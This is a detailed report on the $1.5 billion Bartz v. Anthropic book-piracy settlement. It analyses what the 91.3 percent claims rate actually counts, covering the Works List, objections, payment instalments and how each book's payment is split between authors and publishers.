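# Claims turnout in the $1.5 billion Bartz v. Anthropic book settlement

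## The lawsuit, the settlement and the list of covered books

On 16 April 2026, lawyers for a class of authors and publishers told a federal court in California that rights holders had claimed 91.3 percent of the books in a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Reuters' *Thousands of authors seek share of Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reported that nearly 120,000 authors and other copyright holders were seeking a share. A judge was to decide a month later whether to approve the settlement.

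The deal, the largest settlement ever in a US copyright case, settles *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that three writers filed in 2024. The case came to focus on millions of books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate websites.

### How a class action settlement works

An American class action lets a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same grievance. A settlement binds this whole group, called the class, though most members never speak to the lawyers or enter the courtroom. Because this arrangement can be abused, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* points out, a judge must hold a hearing and find the deal "fair, reasonable, and adequate" before it takes effect. The class in *Bartz* consists of rights holders, meaning people or firms that own the right to reproduce a covered book or are entitled to income from that right. In practice these are authors,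 their heirs and companies, and publishers.

The judge reviews the settlement twice. At the first review, called preliminary approval, the judge decides only whether final approval is likely. If it is, the class is notified. JND Legal Administration, the court-appointed settlement administrator, gathered addresses from writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial databases. Its notices to 506,194 potential class members did not come back as undeliverable. Together, those people had ties to 99.5 percent of the covered books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Some of these notices may still have gone unread. The administrator also sent reminders, issued press releases and ran about 100 million online advertisements.

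A rights holder who wants payment files a claim, a form that can list one book or thousands. The deadline in *Bartz* was 30 March 2026. A rights holder who does nothing still gives up the right to sue, and may not be paid.

Rights holders who preferred to sue separately had until 9 February 2026 to opt out by withdrawing particular books. According to the administrator's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, an opt-out applied to all of a book's owners, so an author who withdrew a title also ended the publisher's chance of payment for it, and vice versa. Owners who changed their minds had until 9 March to bring a book back, and the notice forbade them to ask their co-owners for anything in return.

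Unlike someone who opts out, an objector stays in the class, tells the judge in writing what is wrong with the deal, and can still file a claim in case the judge approves it. The deadline for objections was also 9 February. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) had reported an earlier extension to 29 January. At the fairness hearing, the judge hears from both sides' lawyers and from objectors. Final approval then makes the settlement binding, but under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) it takes effect only after the time to appeal has run out or any appeals have failed.

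### From complaint to settlement

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024. They accused the company of infringing their copyrights by pirating books for its own library and copying those books again to train the large language models that underlie Claude.

Anthropic disclosed the two pirate collections at the centre of the settlement only during the case, shortly before the main round of briefs in early 2025, according to Nelson, Geman and colleagues' *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). In that brief, class counsel (Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, the two firms that the court appointed to represent the class) asked the court to approve the deal. One collection was Library Genesis (LibGen), from which an Anthropic co-founder downloaded at least five million copies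 of books in June 2021. The other was the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), from which the company took at least two million more in July 2022. Anthropic had also taken 196,640 books from a smaller collection named Books3. In 2024 it began to buy print books in bulk, which its contractors cut from their bindings and scanned.

In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued on 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that training language models on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. Fair use is the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission, and judges apply it by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. Alsup held that scanning the print books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because each digital copy only replaced a paper one. But Anthropic had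 put pirated copies into a permanent, general-purpose library and meant to keep them "forever", whether or not it ever trained a model on them, and Alsup found that all four factors weighed against fair use for those copies. He sent the pirated library copies, and the damages for them, to trial.

Later summaries often give the first holding as "training on lawfully acquired books is fair use". The Authors Guild's guide for writers, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, puts it that way, and class counsel say the same in substance. Alsup concluded that "the training use was a fair use", without limiting this to lawfully acquired books. He treated the piracy as a separate act that later training could not excuse.

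On 17 July 2025, Alsup certified a class covering only the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Class Certification*, 2025). He denied the plaintiffs' requests for two other classes, one for the scanned books and one for Books3, where sparse catalogue data made titles and authors too hard to identify.

With a trial set for 1 December, Anthropic asked for permission to appeal and for a pause in the proceedings, but Alsup refused the pause. The two sides had already tried mediation once without success. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Overseeing Biggest Tech, Trump Cases Plans to Go Inactive* (2025) had reported in May that they could start mediation early because Alsup, then 79, expected to leave the bench by the end of the year and wanted to let them talk. A second attempt, under the former judge Layn Phillips, produced a binding term sheet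 on 25 August, and the parties signed the full agreement on 5 September.

Alsup postponed preliminary approval of the settlement at a first hearing on 8 September, sent the parties 34 questions, and gave preliminary approval on 25 September. At the end of December he took inactive status, and the court reassigned the case at random to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who then had to rule on final approval. She had earlier presided over a suit by book authors against OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *As Judge Alsup retires, Bartz v. Anthropic reassigned to Judge Martínez-Olguín* (2025).

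### What the class gives up

Under the agreement's release, class members give up their claims over Anthropic's past torrenting of the listed books (downloading them in pieces from other users' computers, and sharing them in the same way) and its past scanning, retention and use of them. "Use" expressly includes training, research and the development of AI models and products.

Class members keep any claim about what the models produce, even if the output dates from before the settlement. They also keep any claim about conduct after 25 August 2025 or about books not on the agreed list. Anthropic gets no licence for future training, as class counsel stressed in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). In Alsup's shorthand, the class gives up claims about past AI "inputs" and keeps those about outputs.

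Press accounts tend to blur the distinction between downloading and training. Reuters, for example, described the settlement as one over the unauthorised use of books in AI training, although the class that Alsup certified concerned the downloading. Class counsel, by contrast, leave out training. Nelson, Geman and colleagues told the court that members release only claims that arise from "alleged past torrenting", ending the quotation just before the words on scanning and training. The difference matters for most of the class because, as the Authors Guild notes, the fair use ruling on training bound only the three named plaintiffs. Every other rights holder still had a training claim to lose, however weak it looked after June 2025.

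In the agreement, Anthropic also states that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi dataset was in the training corpus of any of its "commercially released" language models. This seems to conflict with the *Order on Fair Use*, in which Alsup recorded that the company had trained various models on portions of both collections. Both can be true if none of those models was commercially released. The case settled before a trial could test Anthropic's statement, which does not mention Books3.

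Besides paying, Anthropic must destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, within thirty days of final judgment, unless it is legally required to preserve them. It may keep its scans of the books it bought.

### From seven million files to 482,460 books

The class includes only rights holders of books that meet three conditions. Anthropic must have downloaded the book from LibGen or PiLiMi. The book must have an ISBN, the standard number that identifies a published book, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent. It must also have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication, and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

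Each of the registration rules has a legal purpose. If a book was registered within five years of publication, its certificate is presumptive proof of the facts stated in it, such as who wrote the book and who owns it. This spared the lawyers hundreds of thousands of separate inquiries. Registration before the infringement, or soon after publication, makes the owner eligible for statutory damages of $200 to $150,000 per work, which a court can award without proof of actual loss.

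The agreement uses a single download date, 10 August 2022. On its face, that is slightly more generous than the definition Alsup first certified, which the Association of American Publishers read as setting a cutoff of June 2021 for some books. For example, a 2019 book that Anthropic copied from LibGen in June 2021 and that the publisher registered in December 2021 would have failed the original test but passes the new one.

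These conditions excluded most of what Anthropic had copied. The seven million figure is a count of files, many of them duplicates. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* lists other exclusions: foreign editions, which often lack an ISBN or a US registration, and books whose owners registered them late or never. Contracts often made the publisher responsible for registration, so some authors' books were excluded because of a publisher's omission. Macmillan has offered to make up the lost award to authors whose books it failed to register.

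To turn the definition into a list, Alsup ordered Anthropic to hand over titles, authors, publishers and ISBNs by 1 August 2025 and the plaintiffs to file a complete list by 1 September, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025). Anthropic had downloaded a catalogue along with the LibGen books. Each row gave one file's ISBN and its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. The plaintiffs' experts could therefore check whether a file was the book listed in the catalogue, then use the ISBN to find the registration. Alsup told them to leave out empty files and correct wrong titles.

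After the settlement, the draft Works List went to Anthropic for revisions, and the final list had 482,460 books. Each has its own copyright registration number, so a book that Anthropic copied five times counts once. The parties agreed, for the purposes of the settlement, that every listed book meets the conditions on publication, registration and downloading, so a claimant has to prove only ownership.

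The list is also closed. Alsup had a sentence added to the class definition to make clear that only listed works are in the class. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) explains that otherwise, if a book met the criteria but was missing from the list, its owner would not receive notice and a later court would be unsure whether the owner could still sue.

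Class counsel argue that the list did not miss many books, because Anthropic had an incentive to include them. The price was $1.5 billion for any total up to 500,000 books, plus $3,000 for each book that Anthropic added beyond that. The company could have added about 17,500 titles at no extra cost and freed itself from liability for all of them, but it did not. This is fair evidence that Anthropic knew of no large group of missing books, but weaker evidence about scattered titles that neither side's matching had picked up. Several objectors raised the making of the list at the fairness hearing, according to press reports that Currier (2026) collected. Martínez-Olguín overruled them on the ground that owners of unlisted books lose nothing, since they get no payment but can still sue.

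### The dates and the money

Alsup had set the fairness hearing for 23 April 2026, but it was moved to 14 May. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), written after the claims deadline, said a further delay seemed possible. One unresolved issue was that class counsel had received objections that were not on the public record. On 8 April, Martínez-Olguín (2026) ordered counsel to file them within two days and to submit a new draft of the approval order that answered them.

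| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Deadline for claims |
| 10 April | Deadline for class counsel to file the remaining objections publicly |
| 16 April | Class counsel report the claims rate to the court |
| 30 April | Deadline for class counsel's revised draft order |
| 14 May | Fairness hearing in San Francisco |
| 21 May | Deadline for further briefs on objections and late opt-outs |
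| 20 July | Final approval and judgment |

Anthropic pays into the fund in four instalments. It paid the first $300 million, which was due within five business days of preliminary approval. Another $300 million was due within five business days of final approval. The remaining $900 million is due in two payments of $450 million, by 25 September 2026 and 25 September 2027, and both earn interest at the three-month Treasury bill rate until Anthropic pays.

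The third and fourth instalments each fall due sooner if Anthropic raises at least $5 billion from a sale of preferred stock or at least $10 billion from a stock market flotation. By March 2026 the company had confirmed a first such financing, which brought the third instalment forward to within thirty days of final approval. Its flotation in mid-November 2026 brought forward the fourth, which the Authors Guild expected within thirty days. The first three instalments add up to $1.05 billion, or 70 percent of the fund. The administrator was due to pay about the same share on each undisputed book in the week of 23 November, with the rest to follow.

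## What "91 percent claimed" counts

The claims rate is the percentage of books on the Works List for which at least one rights holder filed a claim. On 16 April 2026 class counsel reported claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 listed books, or 91.3 percent, leaving 41,970 unclaimed.

MLex's *Bartz class reports 91 percent claim rate in US Anthropic settlement* (2026) quoted the sentence of the filing that gives these totals. Jennifer Keough of JND, the settlement administrator, reported them in a declaration that counsel filed with their report. JND receives and logs the claim forms, so it would know the totals. Anthropic had little reason to dispute the count, since it pays $1.5 billion regardless of how many books rights holders claim.

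The other headline number from that week is less clear. Reuters wrote of nearly 120,000 "authors and other copyright holders", but class counsel had counted claims in their earlier reports to the court. A claim is a form, and one rights holder can submit more than one. An objector named Houghton filed two, and JND logged each under its own number, according to the July approval order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Nearly 120,000 is therefore best read as a count of forms, and the number of separate people and companies who filed them is probably somewhat lower.

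### How the rate rose from January to May

Class counsel gave the court four counts in 2026. The first three percentages in the table are works claimed divided by works listed. For May, counsel gave only the percentage, so the number of works claimed is calculated from it.

| Date (2026) | Claims filed | Works claimed | Share of the Works List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | 56,798 | 161,691 | 33.5% |
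| 19 March | 99,450 | 264,809 | 54.9% |
| 16 April | nearly 120,000 | 440,490 | 91.3% |
| 14 May | not reported | about 447,600 | 92.77% |

Two of these percentages differ from the ones counsel used. In January, class counsel put the claims rate at "nearly 20%" in Geman, Winthrop and colleagues' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). They did not show how they calculated it, and the source of the figure is unclear. Dividing works claimed by works listed gives 33.5 percent, while dividing claims by the 506,194 potential class members whom JND's notices eventually reached gives about 11 percent. Comparing counsel's January figure with the April one overstates the rise. The March difference is trivial, since counsel wrote 54 percent in the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* where rounding would have given 55.

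Between mid-January and 19 March, rights holders filed about 42,700 claims, which added some 103,000 books to the total, an average of between two and three per claim. Over the next four weeks they filed only about 20,500 more, but these added almost 176,000 books, an average of between eight and nine per claim. The likely explanation is a small number of very large claims. Class counsel had told the court in March that they still expected claims from "some of the largest class members". A few organisations can therefore change the claims rate substantially. Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) mentions the Guild's own late push to remind writers of the deadline, which may explain many of the late claims but can hardly explain most of the books.

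At the fairness hearing on 14 May, Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey told the judge that the rate had reached 92.77 percent, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Final Approval of Class Settlement Hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic recap* (2026). That is about 7,100 more claimed books than in April, although the claims deadline had passed on 30 March. Part of the rise may be because JND was still entering valid paper forms weeks later, since these needed only a postmark of 30 March, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Counsel may also have been counting late claims.

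In July the judge wrote that the rate had reached "at least 91.3 percent". The US District Court for the Northern District of California cited Keough's April declaration for that figure, but the wording came from class counsel. Their March draft of the approval order said "at least 54 percent". When they updated it on 30 April, in the *Proposed Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), they changed 54 to 91.3 and kept "at least". The court therefore relied on the April figure, not the higher one that counsel gave orally in May.

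### When a book counts as claimed

Most listed books have at least two rights holders, typically an author and a publisher. The Authors Guild explained in April that a work counts as claimed if any of its rights holders filed, and that an author who did nothing would still receive a share if the publisher had filed.

Suppose a small publisher has ten books on the list, each by a different author. If the publisher files one form for all ten and the authors do nothing, the claims rate for those books is 100 percent, although only one of the eleven rights holders has responded. If instead nine authors file and no one else does, nine of the eleven have responded, but the rate is 90 percent.

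For this reason *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026), an Authors Alliance post from the day of the hearing, warned that nobody outside the process knows what percentage of authors or publishers took part. Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports authors who want wide access to their work, thought the share of rights holders who responded was "likely more modest" than the share of books. Dividing the nearly 120,000 forms by the 506,194 potential class members whom JND reached gives a rough estimate of about 24 percent. This is imprecise because some rights holders filed twice and some people on JND's mailing list will turn out to hold no relevant rights, but the true share would have to be several times higher to come near 91 percent.

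All of these rates also count claims as filed, before JND had finished checking them, which took through the autumn. In early September JND sent every claimant a summary of their claims that also showed who else had claimed each title, according to Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026). Claimants had until November 20 to dispute the payment planned for any book, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. JND would leave a disputed book out of the first round of payments and pay for it once the owners had agreed or the Special Master, the court's neutral decision-maker, had ruled.

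Most such disputes should not change the claims rate. If an author and a publisher disagree over their shares, both have claimed the book, so it still counts as claimed and only the payment is delayed. A book would no longer count if JND rejected every claim on it, for example because the sole claimant turned out not to own the rights. The final number of such cases should appear in the accounting that the judge ordered the parties to file within 21 days of most of the money being paid out.

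The denominator also needs a small correction, because it includes books that nobody can be paid for. By the February deadline, rights holders had validly opted out 1,802 books through 350 requests, but those books stay on the Works List. Without them the list has 480,658 books, and the 440,490 claimed books are 91.6 percent of that. This assumes that none of the claimed books had also been opted out, but one owner may have claimed a book that a co-owner withdrew. If all 1,802 had been both claimed and opted out, the rate would be 438,688 out of 480,658, or just under 91.3 percent. The opt-outs therefore change the rate by at most about a third of a percentage point.

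The judge later accepted two more opt-outs, from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who wrote *Like Water for Chocolate*, and her nephew and co-author Jordi Castells. Esquivel had suffered a stroke and could not read the English notice. Their requests covered six works, too few to affect the percentage.

### 91 percent of what?

The 91 percent figure changes much more if it is measured against all the pirated books, including those not on the list. The list has roughly one book for every fourteen or fifteen of the seven million pirated files. Duplicates among the files exaggerate the gap. Even so, Writer Beware, a website that tracks bad practice in publishing, wrote that foreign books and books without a US registration made up the vast majority of the pirated works.

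The only estimate of how many such books there were comes from Lea Bishop, a law professor who objected to the settlement. She told the court that foreign works outside the class could number more than two million, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). If she is right, the 440,490 claimed books are less than a fifth of the combined total of listed books and excluded foreign books. Including unregistered American books would lower the share further. However, her number is an advocate's estimate, and neither side has published a count of the distinct titles in the two libraries.

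Both denominators are valid, but for different purposes. A rate based on the Works List measures the share of books covered by the settlement that an owner claimed, which is the right measure for dividing the fund. It doesn't measure how much of the piracy the settlement paid for, because owners of books not on the list could not file claims. It is therefore untrue that rights holders claimed 91 percent of "the books Anthropic pirated."

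### Objections from owners outside the list

By the court's count, nearly thirty of the 54 people and companies that wrote to it about the settlement asked it to widen the class or the list. Some were independent authors who had never registered their books. George Tombs and another writer, Leahy, objected to the ISBN rule because journal articles do not have ISBNs. Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti, Longanesi and Bollati Boringhieri, also objected. Matthew Chase wanted the list to include works he had published under a pseudonym. According to Authors Alliance, he said at the hearing that the method of compiling the list failed authors who had followed the Copyright Office's practice on pen names.

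The foreign owners had the better legal argument. American law protects foreign books even without U.S. registration, and Bishop pointed out that their owners can sue in the United States without registering first. A foreign publisher therefore had little reason to register. But Alsup had built the class around statutory damages, which do depend on timely registration. Without them, each owner would have had to prove their losses from the copying book by book, and the case would have been much harder to run as a class action.

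In the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement*, class counsel answered by quoting a court in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill litigation, which said that people were "clamoring to get in" to a settlement because it was so desirable. They repeated the point at the hearing. The point is true but limited, because a person with an unregistered book was comparing about $3,000 with an uncertain lawsuit, and almost any payment looks good beside that. Counsel also argued that outsiders have no standing (no legal right to be heard) because they lose nothing under the settlement.

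Counsel defended the ISBN rule in the *Proposed Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, writing that matching books to registrations by title or author's name alone would be "difficult, costly, and prone to error". They added that the registration rule excluded no type of author, since anyone can register a book. This second argument is weak, because most authors learned of the piracy years after it was too late to register.

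The judge was not satisfied with counsel's first replies. After the hearing, she gave them a week to submit another draft order "substantively addressing objections". She also refused to reject objections on the procedural grounds counsel had raised, partly because counsel had known of some objections and chosen not to file them publicly.

The judge still ruled against every request to widen the class. The US District Court for the Northern District of California struck the objections of people outside the class because they lacked standing. They included Bishop, who had called herself an "improperly excluded class member" and whom the judge had already refused to let speak at the hearing. The judge adopted Alsup's reasons from the year before for the rules on registration and ISBNs. Her main answer was that owners of unlisted books keep all their claims against Anthropic.

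Those claims may be worth very little to an owner without a timely registration. At the preliminary approval hearing, Alsup observed that Anthropic could lawfully have bought a used copy of a book for a dollar and scanned it, so damages might have been as low as "$1 or $5 or $10". He was talking about the class, whose members could at least seek statutory damages. An owner without a timely registration must prove an actual loss, and few lawyers would take a case over one book on those terms. An owner whose book met all the rules but was missed when the list was made is in a much better position, because statutory damages are still available.

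Widening the class to include two million foreign books would also have raised the settlement's price by almost $6 billion, at the agreed $3,000 for each book beyond 500,000. Writer Beware considered Bishop's objection a long shot partly because Anthropic had settled to avoid a bill of that kind.

### Several books under one registration

Victoria Pinder's objection differed because she is in the class and is due a share of the settlement. Pinder self-publishes her novels and used a group registration, which covers several books with one registration number. The settlement counts each registration number as one work, so the whole group earns one payment. Courthouse News Service (2026) reported in *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* that one class member told the judge, in substance, that the works list undercounts.

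Accounts differ on how many books Pinder lost in this way. In her written objection, she said the settlement treated more than forty novels as one. Authors Alliance reported from the hearing that four of her works appear on the list under a single number. Perhaps only four of the forty are on the list. Before any costs, she can expect about $3,000, the amount of one share. Separate registrations would have brought her about $12,000 for four books or $120,000 for forty. Natasha Grace raised a similar complaint and asked for a procedure for authors to submit missing titles.

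Pinder said that when she raised this with class counsel, they told her that counting each book separately could give her a "windfall". Their draft order said only that any author can register books individually. Authors Alliance noted that this did not address her point, which seems right. She had registered her books lawfully and on time, and could not have known that the choice of form would later matter.

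A practical reason to count by registration number was that a count by title would have needed a new round of matching. Some entries on the list have an ISBN that belongs to one book and a registration number that belongs to another. Class counsel told the court that in such cases the registration number determines which book is covered, because it is the only piece of information that appears exactly 482,460 times, once for each work.

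The judge overruled the group-registration objections along with those from people whose books were not on the list, because only listed works are in the class. This leaves unclear whether the list covers everything under Pinder's registration number or only one novel. If it covers everything, she has given up her claims on several novels in return for one payment. If it covers only one novel, she can still sue over the others. Counsel's rule about registration numbers suggests the first reading, and the judge's reasoning suggests the second.

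Because of group registrations, the 482,460 works contain more than 482,460 books, though nobody has said how many more. Group registrations probably have little effect on the claims rate, since a group counts once in both the numerator and the denominator.

### Books that publishers failed to register

Some writers discovered through the settlement that their publishers had not registered their books, although their contracts required it. Stacy Werner, a lawyer who has written seven books, raised the problem at the hearing. The court ruled that owners of unlisted books can still sue Anthropic, but this does not help these writers much, because without registration they also cannot get statutory damages.

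Macmillan was the only publisher Writer Beware knew had offered compensation. The trade newsletter Publishers Lunch obtained the message Macmillan was sending to authors and agents who asked about unregistered books. "This was largely our mistake and we take full responsibility," Macmillan wrote, promising to pay authors what they "otherwise would have been paid under the settlement". Writer Beware also saw an email from a literary agency confirming the promise.

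Keeping the promise will take some work because Macmillan first has to establish that Anthropic downloaded the book, and as far as Writer Beware knew, only one of the two pirate collections, LibGen, is open to the public. The wording suggests that an author would get only the author's share, usually half of the payment for an ordinary trade book. Macmillan has not said how many books are affected. Any payments will come from Macmillan's own money and will not affect the claims rate.

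No other publisher is publicly known to have made its authors such an offer. Two days after final approval, an author at another house calculated her loss in a post that Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduced. Her first publisher, Bantam, had registered two of her books and failed to register three. At $1,500 for an author's half, the three unregistered books cost her $4,500, while Bantam stood to collect $3,000 as its half of the payment for the other two. She thought Bantam should send her the $3,000.

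## Whether authors or publishers filed the claims

Neither class counsel nor JND, the settlement administrator, appears to have published a count of how many claims came from authors and how many from publishers. In its July approval order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California cites JND's April declaration only for the number of books claimed. Counsel announced a higher percentage at the May hearing, but Authors Alliance's account of the hearing mentions no breakdown. In late November, when the first payments were due, the Authors Guild still gave writers only the total number of claimed books.

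JND almost certainly has data on whether authors or publishers filed the claims. Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* (2026) explained that claimants had to name each book's other rights holders and their type on JND's form. JND also wrote to people who had not filed. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer, tried to opt out on 30 June, and the judge refused partly because JND had mailed him a "non-filing claimant notice" two months earlier. The name of that letter suggests that someone else, probably his publisher, had already claimed his book. By September JND could tell every claimant who else had filed for each title.

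A breakdown by type of claimant may still never appear. The judge asked for the final accounting to include class members' recurring complaints, in addition to the court's standard requirements, but she did not ask for this breakdown.

### Books, forms and people

Jane Friedman's *High claim rate in Anthropic lawsuit*, an item from her publishing-industry newsletter, gives the April count as 440,490 books and 119,876 claims. Neither number shows how many authors took part.

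If a university press files a claim for a history book it published, and the author throws away JND's letter, the result is one claim and one claimed work. The author is still due a share.

Amazon Publishing, Amazon's own book publisher, decided not to claim and assigned its right to the money to its authors, according to Writer Beware's *Deadline Approaching to File a Claim in the Anthropic Settlement*. If it published a thriller, the thriller's author would therefore file alone, which again makes one claim and one claimed work.

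Hachette publishes a novel, and both the novelist and Hachette file. That makes two claims but still one claimed work.

Together the three books produced four claims and a claims rate of 100 percent, and two of the three authors took part. If the thriller had come from an ordinary publisher that filed while the author did nothing, the number of claims and the claims rate would be the same, but only one of the three authors would have taken part.

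Press reports and court papers have confused counts of claims, books and people. Reuters reported the number of claims as a number of people. Writer Beware treated a percentage of books as a percentage of people when it wrote that "class participation" stood at 91.3 percent. In the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement*, class counsel compared their March figure of 54 percent of books with a claims rate of 9.26 percent in an earlier case, but that rate was a share of 9,374 class members. The closest equivalent in *Bartz* would have been the 99,450 claims filed by then, divided by the 506,194 potential class members whom JND had reached. That gives about 20 percent, which is still about twice the rate in the earlier case.

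### What publishers told their authors

Two of the largest trade publishers told authors to file for themselves. Penguin Random House said that an author and a publisher are separate class members, that their claims do not cancel each other out, and that it could not file for its authors. Hachette's *Anthropic Settlement Claims Process FAQs* gave the same answer. Hachette also said it would file its own claims for books to which it held publishing rights between July 2021 and August 2022, including any whose rights had since returned to the author.

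In its *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* (2026), University of California Press said it intended to file for all its eligible titles and had given JND its authors' contact details. It told authors to file as well, so that JND would have their current details. Penguin Random House was firmer, telling authors that they had to submit a form "to guarantee" that they were eligible for payment. A University of California Press author could reasonably have concluded that the form was a formality. If other university presses gave similar advice, scholars may have filed less often than novelists, though no public figures exist to test this.

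Publishers could claim many books on one form. Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* gave owners of many works a separate email address for help with filing, and Hachette said that a bulk form was generally available for 50 or more titles. A bulk form counts as one claim, even if it lists 20,000 books.

Everyone else used an online form that could not be saved halfway through, as Hachette warned. According to Authors Alliance, Lea Bishop, the law professor whose objection the judge struck, argued that requiring claims at all burdened authors and benefited publishers. Her argument has some merit, because a large publisher can give the job to its legal department. But an author with two or three books had a fairly short form to fill in, and class counsel offered help by phone and video.

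Some publishers may also have failed to claim some of their books. Jane Friedman warned in *Anthropic settlement database may list distributors, not publishers, for included works* that even sizeable publishers might not realise they had unclaimed titles, because the database could show a distributor's name instead of theirs.

### Works per claim

The counts that class counsel gave the court show roughly when filers with many books submitted their claims. The last column below shows the number of newly claimed books per new claim in each period.

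| Period (2026) | New claims | Newly claimed works | New works per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 January | 56,798 | 161,691 | 2.8 |
| 14 January to 19 March | 42,652 | 103,118 | 2.4 |
| 19 March to 16 April | 20,426 | 175,681 | 8.6 |
| All claims to 16 April | 119,876 | 440,490 | 3.7 |

The average after 19 March was more than three times the 2.7 works per claim in the months before. These averages understate how many books the forms listed, because each book is counted only the first time it is claimed. If a publisher filed in late March for 50,000 books and authors had already claimed 20,000 of them, its form would add only 30,000 to the total. The late filers may therefore have listed many more than 175,681 books.

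The large filers' share can be estimated roughly. If all 20,426 late claims had brought in new books at the previous period's rate of 2.4 each, they would have added about 49,000. The other 126,000 or so, more than a quarter of the Works List, must then have come from unusually long forms. A handful of publishers could account for them, since Authors Alliance notes that some large publishers hold rights in tens of thousands of works.

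The same numbers suggest that authors claimed at most about 65 percent of the books on the list. If an author had filed for every one of the 264,809 books claimed by 19 March, and every late claim came from an author and added 2.4 new books, authors would have claimed about 314,000 books. The real figure is probably lower, because publishers had surely filed for some of the earlier books whose authors had not. It could be higher only if the late-filing authors had many more books each than earlier claimants, or if JND had been slow to log long forms that authors or their estates sent in before 19 March. Neither seems likely on a scale that would bring authors near 91 percent.

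### Claims compared with notices

Dividing the 119,876 claims by the 506,194 people JND reached gives the rough response rate of 24 percent. The rate falls to 20 percent if it includes all 594,945 people JND had found addresses for. JND sent 419,985 letters and 293,515 emails.

The number of claims is higher than the number of rights holders who filed, because some people filed twice and some claimants probably own no rights to the books. The Authors Guild found that some literary agents had claimed 15 percent of the payment on clients' books, but agents are not rights holders and must collect any commission from the author. People who never received a notice could also file, so some claims may have come from outside the 506,194.

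The number of people contacted is also too high, which lowers the percentage. JND described the people on its mailing list only as potential class members. Some had probably signed away all their rights, including any royalties, or contributed only to a different edition of the listed book. For the response rate to reach 91 percent, however, the true number of rights holders would have to be about 131,000. That would mean almost three-quarters of the people JND reached were not rights holders, which is hard to believe because the list was built partly from publishers' own records.

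Publishers are probably a small part of both numbers. There are far fewer publishing companies than authors, and a company with thousands of books can file once. Most of the 119,876 forms therefore probably came from authors, their heirs and their companies, even though publishers may have claimed more of the books. So the 24 percent, despite its flaws, is a better guide to authors' participation than the 91 percent. The share of books claimed by an author is probably higher than 24 percent, because writers with several books on the list had more money at stake.

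### What the rate says about authors' participation

Authors Alliance cautioned against reading the claims rate as participation because it presumed that large publishers had known about the case and claimed their books. It had no list of claimants, but Hachette and University of California Press had both announced that they would file, and the late jump in the number of books claimed is hard to explain unless large publishers did so.

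Others read the figure as a sign of broad participation. Writer Beware called the 92.77 percent announced at the hearing an "opt-in rate" and found it extraordinary for a class action. It had earlier attributed the high turnout to the unusually large payment, the publicity and outreach by authors' groups. The Authors Guild also welcomed the April result as a high turnout. Class counsel had gone further in March, telling the court that class members had "voted overwhelmingly" to accept the deal.

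The settlement binds rights holders who do nothing, so "opt-in rate" is the wrong term for claims turnout. A claim also doesn't necessarily show support for the deal, because after the opt-out deadline, an author who disliked it could only claim the money or risk going without it.

There is still good evidence that many authors took part. In January, class counsel said in the *Joint Case Management Statement* that they had communicated with more than 20,000 class members and that some of their webinars had drawn over 1,000 sign-ups. By 19 March, claims covered more than half the list, though some of the largest class members had yet to file. Writer Beware's explanation fits those first 99,450 claims well but fits the late jump less well, because a publisher with thousands of eligible books and a legal department did not need a reminder from an authors' group.

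The disputes that followed in the autumn are further evidence that authors filed alongside their publishers, because JND can flag a disagreement over percentages only if at least two claimants have filed for the same book. In September the Authors Guild reported that some publishers had claimed 100 percent by mistake when they meant to accept the default split, and that JND was correcting their forms and emailing the affected class members.

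## How the payment for one book is divided between author and publisher

Every claimed book receives the same amount, regardless of sales. Under the *Plan of Allocation and Distribution* (2025), which class counsel filed on 22 September, JND subtracts fees, expenses and reserves from the fund and divides the rest by the number of claimed books. It then divides each book's payment among the people and companies that own rights in it. For most trade books, half goes to the author and half to the publisher.

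### Why both sides have a right to payment

A novelist who signs with a trade publisher usually keeps the copyright but gives the publisher an exclusive licence to publish the book in return for royalties. The Authors Guild explains that American copyright law then treats the publisher as the legal owner of the publishing right. The novelist is the beneficial owner, who no longer controls the right but still earns money from it. An author who signs over the whole copyright and keeps only a royalty is also a beneficial owner. When Anthropic copied the novel, it infringed a right in which both author and publisher had a stake, and either could have sued.

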